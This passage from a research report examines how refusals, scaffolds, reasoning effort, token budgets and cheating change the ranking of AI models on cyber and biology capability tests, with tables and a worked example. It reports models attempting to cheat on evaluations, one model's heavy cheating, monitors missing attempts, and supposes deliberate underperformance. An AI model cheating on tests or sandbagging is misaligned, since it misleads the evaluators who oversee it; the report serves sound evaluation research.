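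1 − *q*<sub>B</sub>/*q*<sub>A</sub>

of the tasks. With skills of 80% and 60%, a refusal rate of just over 25% is enough to put the better model second.

*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) measured how often eight models refuse offensive-security work. In its realistic setting, each model had five attempts at 20 web security tasks. GPT-5.2 refused 62% of the time, GPT-5.1 Codex about 21%, and the other six models 5% or less.

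A helpful-only version of GPT-5.2 could therefore score far higher, while a model that rarely refuses would gain almost nothing from the same change. Models that are both skilled and cautious have the most to gain. The same thing happened in biology when OpenAI removed refusals from gpt-oss.

In a simpler setting, six of the eight models refused between 70% and 100% of the time. Jones and colleagues multiplied the share of tasks each model could solve, measured separately, by the share it didn't refuse. On this combined measure, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all scored 0%. Nemotron Super, a much weaker model that often failed to use its tools properly, scored 2% because it hardly ever refused. An evaluator who relied on these scores would have ranked it above the other three.

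A model's refusal rate also varies from test to test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every task in the simpler setting and none in the realistic one. Evaluators therefore need to count refusals on the test that produced the ranking, rather than use a single estimate to correct all of a model's scores.

Counting refusals takes care. Gringras compared the common method of searching for typical refusal phrases with a language model that read each response. The phrase search would have created, reversed or overstated four of five findings.

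Developers can avoid most of these problems by giving evaluators a version that refuses less. METR (2026) had access to the final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and to a version it calls "railfree", which presumably lacked the usual safeguards. Berriche and colleagues had the hosts' content filters turned off for the two closed models. A quick ranking by someone without such access could place the same models lower.

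As with fine-tuning, the importance of the cautious model's rise depends on the attacker. Refusals may stop some users of a closed model, but not someone who can retrain an open-weight one. A model could also deliberately underperform, which would lower its default rank without an obvious refusal. Fine-tuning might then raise its score more than that of an equally skilled model that did not underperform.

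### Cheating

Refusals and most scoring faults make a model look weaker than it is, while cheating makes it look stronger. AISI defines cheating as any action that breaks a task's rules or falls outside its scope, with or without intent to deceive.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reported that all five models checked sometimes tried to cheat on the institute's cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists the rates.

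| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4's rate comes from 475 runs. If the other models had about as many, the difference between the highest and lowest rates is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Chance could easily explain the differences between neighbours in the table. AISI used a language model as a monitor to find the attempts, and regards the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some.

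More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less often than less capable ones. AISI thinks the way a developer trains a model has a large influence on how often it cheats. The effect on a ranking is therefore hard to predict, since an evaluator can't assume that cheating inflates all scores equally or only exaggerates the best model's lead.

These are rates of attempted cheating, and many attempts fail. AISI also reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and to its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them. Without that review, cheating could have affected the models' ranking, because GPT-5.5 tried to cheat in 3.6% more of its runs than Mythos Preview did, and its lead on AISI's hardest short tasks was only 2.8 points.

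Successful cheating seems to be much rarer, at least among older models. In 2025, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI searched the centre's past test records and found that cheating had produced a successful result in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench and at least 4.8% on an internal test of known vulnerabilities. A rate of 0.3% is too small to affect most comparisons, but 4.8% could reverse the order of two close models if most of the cheating came from one of them. As a rough rule, discounting the cheating won't reverse a lead that is larger than the leader's rate of successful cheating.

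METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a model's result can depend heavily on how the evaluator counts runs in which the model cheated. METR estimates how long a software task can be, in human working time, for a model to complete it half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested in its standard scaffold.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
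|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The first figure, METR's usual measure, puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Counting the cheating attempts as successes would add more than 250 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates reliable, so the model's rank is uncertain.

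Each of the three ways to score a cheating attempt can bias the comparison. Counting the attempt as a success gives the model credit for a task it may not be able to do. Counting it as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which may be wrong. Discarding it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. If two models keep the same order under all three methods, cheating probably doesn't explain that order. If the order changes, an evaluator should close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks.

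Stronger elicitation could make cheating more common. Internet access, more tools and longer runs help a model solve a task properly, but they also give it more ways to cheat. METR believes that a scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task can also affect how often a model cheats. Two scaffolds could therefore rank models differently because one led to more cheating, and only a check of the transcripts would reveal this.

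## How often a default ranking picks the wrong model to test first

Five comparisons of models on cyber or biology tasks report enough to show which model led before and after stronger elicitation. The leader changed in three of them, so an evaluator who thoroughly tested only the default leader would have chosen the wrong model more often than not. The eventual leader was outside the default top three in only one comparison, so testing the top three thoroughly would usually have included the right model.

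### The comparisons side by side

The table lists the comparisons with more than two models. The first five rows are cyber tests, the next two are biology tests, and the last four measure other skills. A dash means the study doesn't report enough to fill the cell. Pairs that tied in either ranking don't count as having kept their order.

| Test | Models | Quick run | Stronger run | Pairs that kept their order | New leader? | Eventual leader in default top three? |
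|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Test, two scaffolds | 5 | Terminus 2 | Claude Code | 7 of 10 | Yes | Yes |
| SWE-Test, one added tool | 7 | No checking tool | Checking tool | 16 of 21 | No | Yes |
| KaliBench | 21 | No hints | Documentation | 173 of 210 | Yes | Yes |
| CyberGym | 11 (4 rerun) | Reasoning mostly off or minimal | Reasoning on | – | Yes | No |
| AISI capture-the-flag tasks | 10 | Small token budget | 50 million tokens | – | – | – |
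| DRYLAB-Bench | 14 | No tools | Biology software | 71 of 91 | No | Yes |
| LABBench2 | – | No tools | Mainly search and code | – | – | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 5 | PI (minimal scaffold) | OpenHands | 8 of 10 | Yes | Yes |
| GAIA | – | General scaffold | Purpose-built scaffold | About 58% | Yes | – |
| NQ-Open | 61 | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | About 75% | No | Yes |
| Zeng and colleagues' three task groups | 50 | Examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning | 47% to 77% | – | – |

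In the four cyber and biology comparisons with full rankings, 70% to 82% of model pairs kept their order. Between 10% and 22% reversed, and the rest were ties.

The leader changed in three of the five comparisons, which is very weak evidence about the general rate. Even if the five were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 95%, and two of them come from the same study. The top-three result is more encouraging. The default top three included the eventual leader in four of the five comparisons, while three models drawn at random from each list would have included it in 1.7 on average.

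Each of the three changes of leader is open to doubt. Chance could explain the one on SWE-Test, and GPT-5's final lead on CyberGym was only slightly larger than its standard error. KaliBench has enough questions to rule out chance, but GLM-5.2's fall from first to 11th there is odd enough that a fault may have caused it.

The DRYLAB-Bench row leaves out Claude Fable 5 because it refused nearly every run. The share of pairs that kept their order would be 89% if refusals counted as failures, and 47% among the six models that rarely refused. Kimi-K3 would stay first either way.

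Under stronger elicitation, the default leader finished 7 points behind the new leader in SWE-Test, 8 points behind on Terminal-Bench 4, and probably 4 points or less behind on CyberGym. In these cases the evaluator would have started with a model almost as capable as the best one.

The table leaves out comparisons of only two models, because both would always be in the top three. Among these, the order reversed in Cybench's guided runs but held in the international joint testing exercise. The table also leaves out the eight cybersecurity question sets that Berriche and colleagues repaired, because repairing a faulty test isn't elicitation. The leading model stayed the same on seven of them.

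### Why there is no single rate

Researchers mostly chose these cases for purposes other than measuring reversals. Wang and colleagues reran four of their eleven models with more reasoning, and GPT-5's jump was striking enough that they reported it early in their paper. A study that found no change would probably get less attention, so the published cases may overstate how often the top-ranked model changes.

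Studies also differ in what they count as a default run. In KaliBench's, models had to recall exact commands without help. In AISI's July 2026 comparison of open and closed models, they had five attempts at each task, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI's default run was arguably more generous than CyberGym's stronger run, in which each model made one attempt of at most 100 steps. A default run with little help or budget leaves more room for models to change rank.

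The rate also depends on how far apart the candidates are, so an average over close and distant pairs would describe neither kind. GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on all three of Irregular's cyber test suites. It averaged a 59% success rate against Sol's 27% on CyScenarioBench, which tests complete attacks, and 63% against 14% on the easy challenges in FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware. A reasonable quick run would probably rank those two correctly. But it could easily put GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview in either order, since they were nearly level on AISI's tasks.

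Finally, few of the tasks measure hazardous skills, and some of the tests are small. DRYLAB-Bench has 30 tasks and the SWE-Test scaffold comparison has 60, so some of the reversals are noise. AISI found that newer models did better than their predecessors on average but worse on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. A quick test that happened to include many of those tasks would rank the older model higher.

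### The model that a CyberGym shortlist would have missed

A shortlist of three would have failed only on CyberGym, where GPT-5 ranked behind Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 in the low-effort run.

GPT-5 narrowly missed third place, solving 117 of the 1,507 tasks while GPT-4.1 solved 141. The difference is 1.6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1 point. An evaluator who treated gaps of less than two standard errors as ties would have kept GPT-5 on the list, even without knowing how it responds to reasoning.

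Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on a task closer to real use. They gave both models the code of 431 open-source projects and asked them to find any vulnerability, with GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. GPT-4.1 found 7 previously unknown vulnerabilities and GPT-5 found 22. Both models found 4 of the same ones, GPT-5 alone found 18, and GPT-4.1 alone found 3. If either model had been equally likely to be the one that found each of those 21, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.15% of the time.

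An evaluator using the shortlist would therefore have fully tested GPT-4.1 but not GPT-5, which found three times as many new flaws. The overall loss is harder to estimate because Claude Sonnet 4 was also on the shortlist, and the researchers didn't include it in this search. Its benchmark score with reasoning was close to GPT-5's, so it might have found about as many flaws.

Avoiding the mistake would have been fairly cheap. Running all 1,507 tasks without reasoning costs about $3,000, or roughly $2 per task. At that price, a pilot of 100 tasks would cost about $200 per model, or $2,200 for all eleven, plus the extra cost of reasoning. A pilot of that size would have had about an 80% chance of detecting a gain as large as the 14 points GPT-5 gained from reasoning.

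### When a wrong order does no harm

A reversal has no lasting effect if the evaluator tests both models anyway. In 2026, AISI published separate cyber reports on Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3. An incorrect quick ranking of those three would have changed only the order in which AISI tested them.

The order also matters less when the decision depends on a threshold. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, describes the assessments in developers' safety frameworks. These focus on whether a model has any of the capabilities that the developer specified in advance, and the result informs what the developer does next. If two models are both above the threshold, or both below it, the developer should treat them the same, whichever is better.

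Suppose a developer set its threshold as a score on SWE-Test. The model that led by default finished with 35%, and the one that overtook it finished with 42%. Picking the wrong model would change the decision only if the threshold lay between those scores. Real thresholds describe capabilities rather than a score on one test, but the same reasoning applies.

This protection fails if the evaluator tests only the default leader, finds it below the threshold and clears every lower-ranked model without testing it properly. This mistake can happen even when the leader and the overlooked model are close, since the overlooked model only has to be slightly above the threshold.

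A short delay is usually harmless too. AISI's standard tests take one to two weeks once the light tests are finished, so testing the second-best model first might delay the best one by about that long. Computing adds little time or expense. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would cost about $2,000 at the median price Help Net Security reports, and each typically takes less than a day. The delay is more serious if the developer releases the model in the meantime, especially an open-weight model, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded it.

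### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator has five models, ranked A to E under default elicitation, and can fully test only two. To calculate how often the best model goes untested, we need the probability that each pair changes order under stronger elicitation.

A simple assumption is that each reversed pair makes an elicited ranking less likely by the same factor, φ. Statisticians call this the Mallows model. Neighbours in the default ranking then swap with probability φ/(1 + φ), and the model in default place *k* finishes first with probability

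φ<sup>*k*−1</sup> / (1 + φ + φ² + φ³ + φ⁴).

If φ is 1/3, neighbours swap 25% of the time. Models two places apart swap 13% of the time, those three places apart 7%, and A and E 3%. On average, 16% of the ten pairs reverse, the same share as in KaliBench.

The evaluator runs the full tests one after the other, and each takes two weeks.

- A is the best model 67% of the time, and the evaluator starts with the right one.
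- B is the best 22% of the time, and the evaluator reaches it two weeks late.
- C, D or E is the best 11% of the time, and the evaluator never tests it fully.

Only some misses in the last group are dangerous. Suppose that in 30% of the group, the missed model is above a danger threshold and both tested models are below it. The evaluator would then overlook a dangerous model about 3% of the time.

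The results depend heavily on how often neighbours swap.

| Chance that neighbours swap | A is the best model | Best model is in the top two | Best model is in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 25% | 67% | 89% | 97% |
| 33% | 52% | 77% | 90% |
| 50% (ranking is useless) | 20% | 40% | 60% |

Running a third full test would cut the chance of missing the best model from 11% to 3%. A better quick ranking could reduce it further. If a small pilot with stronger elicitation cut the chance that adjacent models swap places from 25% to 10%, the evaluator would miss the best model only about 1% of the time with just two full tests.

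The example probably understates the chance that the last-ranked model moves to first, which it treats as very unlikely because the model would have to overtake all four others. A strong model can rank last by default because it refuses most of the questions or because the test software cuts it off before it answers, and correcting that one problem can move it to first. The evaluator has to look for such models separately.

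### How evaluators choose which models to test

Official rules for choosing which models to test rely less on default scores than one might expect. In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), AISI acknowledged that it couldn't test every released model. It selected models by estimating the risk that they had harmful capabilities. It named two proxies for this risk, training compute and how accessible the model would be, and planned to develop more rigorous estimates. The criteria don't mention benchmark scores.

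At the next step, AISI's expert testers used default scores from automated question sets to decide where to look. The same document describes these question sets as broad but shallow tools that give a baseline and can inform deeper investigations. Under AISI's later system of tiers, a rank reversal could cause a model to miss the more careful tests because it looked weak in the light ones.

CAISI seems to consider more than scores when choosing which models to test. Its 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are all about Chinese open-weight models, and it ran American models mainly for comparison. An evaluator with that focus needs to know which Chinese model is strongest and how far it trails the leaders, so a reversal among the American models would matter less.

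The European code of practice relies more directly on comparing models, through its exemption for "similarly safe" models. The risk from this exemption is fairly small if both models' scores come from tests with good elicitation, but larger if a developer can use ordinary benchmark scores to show that its model is similar.

Anthropic's decision to run only automated biology tests on Claude Sonnet 5 is the clearest example of a developer making a relative judgement. Those tests included some elicitation, so their results were stronger evidence than those of a default run.

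Choosing which checkpoint of a model to test raises the same problem on a smaller scale. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview that AISI received couldn't complete Cooling Tower, a cyber range that simulates industrial control systems. A newer checkpoint became the first model to complete both of AISI's ranges. An evaluator who ranked Mythos Preview by the first checkpoint would have underestimated the later one, even with no change in elicitation.

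### How much margin to allow

AISI's 2024 criteria don't add a margin for later elicitation. If a rule based on compute allowed for the range of improvements after training that Heim and Koessler accept, its cut-off would be 5 to 20 times lower and it would cover many more models.

The tally is a rough guide for setting a rule based on test scores. A fixed margin in percentage points works badly. GPT-5 trailed the default leader on CyberGym by 10 points, but the leader scored only 18%, so a 10-point margin would include any model that scored above 8%. Comparing the odds of success, as CAISI's ability scale does, works better.

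| Test | Default leader | Eventual leader's default score | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Test | 20.7% | 10.0% | 2.3 |
| CyberGym | 17.9% | 7.7% | 2.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 60% | 30% | 3.5 |

In each case the eventual leader started with more than a quarter of the default leader's odds, so a rule that kept every model above that threshold would have kept all three eventual leaders. It would have kept two of the five models on SWE-Test, three of the five on Terminal-Bench 4, and at least four of the eleven on CyberGym.

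A factor of four in odds is about 240 points on CAISI's scale. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 460 points behind GPT-5.5, so the rule would have excluded it. But the rule can keep models that have little chance of finishing first. GPT-5.6 Sol had just over a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's odds on CyScenarioBench, so it would have stayed on the list, although Astra led on all of Irregular's suites.

This rule fits three past cases, so it needs a test on new data before anyone relies on it. It also assumes the default score is sound. No reasonable margin would have included a model that scored close to zero because it refused or the software cut it off.

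### Comparing the remedies

The costs below are for testing ten candidate models on AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks. They are based on about $10 per run, the average AISI reported with a limit of 50 million tokens. They exclude staff time, which is often the larger cost.

| Remedy | Computing cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with stronger elicitation, 20 tasks per model | $2,000 | Detects only large gains |
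| One long run per task, reported as a curve | $7,100 | Uses only one scaffold |
| Three scaffolds, best score kept | $21,300 | Favours models that get more tries |
| One extra model on the shortlist, tested five times in three set-ups | $10,650 | Takes another one to two weeks |

In a pilot of 20 tasks, a score between 20% and 40% has a standard error of 9 to 11 points. A pilot that small can't separate two models with similar scores, but it can detect a 30-point gain from a better scaffold, like the one Qwen3.7-Max made in SWE-Test.

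The pilot's tasks also have to be short enough for its token budget. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. No model completed The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens. A pilot limited to 10 million would have recorded no completions, although counting completed steps would still have separated some of the models.

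According to The Decoder, a 100-million-token test on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the same budget, DeepSeek could be run about 71 times for each Claude run. Equal budgets may fairly reflect what an attacker could buy, but they don't compare the models at equal effort.

**Scores at matched budgets.** Long runs also show how a model would score at any smaller token budget. McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens each attempt had used when it first succeeded, then counted the successes within a given budget. An evaluator can use the same runs to check whether the ranking of two models reverses as the budget grows.

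Stopping a run early and extending its curve makes the forecast sensitive to a single success. On 71 tasks with one attempt each, one extra success during the last doubling of the token budget adds 4.7 percentage points per tenfold increase in budget to the estimated slope. This would raise a forecast projected from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million by 6 points. AISI is developing ways to forecast high-budget results from runs with smaller budgets. It is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a larger budget still lets a model solve new tasks.

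Testing each model with several scaffolds and keeping its best score catches models that happen to work badly with one scaffold, which a curve from a single scaffold would miss. Every model must get the same number of tries, because more tries tend to raise the best score. Otherwise the comparison will favour whichever model got more, which is likely to be the one staff already expect to win, because they will spend more time on it.

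An evaluator can widen the shortlist to include near-ties without running new tests, just by calculating the standard errors of existing scores. But small tests produce many ties. On 71 tasks, a model scoring 25% is statistically tied with any model above about 12%, so the list could grow well beyond what the evaluator has the capacity to test.

Models that refuse often are also easy to find. The evaluator can divide a model's score by the share of tasks it didn't refuse and check whether the result is high enough to put the model on the list. A model that scores 12% and refuses 60% of tasks gets an adjusted score of 30%. This is only a rough guide, because a model may refuse the tasks it would find hardest or easiest, and a model that refuses nearly everything leaves too few answers to judge.

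This check may become more important as developers strengthen their safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which try to get past a model's safeguards, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If an outside evaluator met the same refusal rates on ordinary test tasks, Astra would need almost five times Sol's success rate on attempted tasks to match Sol's overall score, so the stronger model could easily rank second.

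**Stopping early where the answer is clear.** An evaluator can free up resources for some of these remedies by doing fewer repeated runs. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, an open-source tool that ends a test once its estimate of a model's score is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks, it saved 57% to 97% of the planned runs without affecting the estimates. *Knowing When to Stop*, the paper behind the tool, gives a typical design of 200 questions with ten attempts at each. Cutting those 2,000 runs by 57% would leave 860. A quick test with one attempt per task has far fewer repeats to cut, and AISI accepts that leaner designs save less.

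To choose a shortlist, the evaluator could stop early on models that are clearly in or out and use the resources saved to test those near the cut-off more. But optstop assesses only how well a run has measured the model in the chosen set-up. GPT-5's low-effort score on CyberGym already had a standard error of 0.7 points, so more runs at that setting would not have shown what the model could do with more reasoning.
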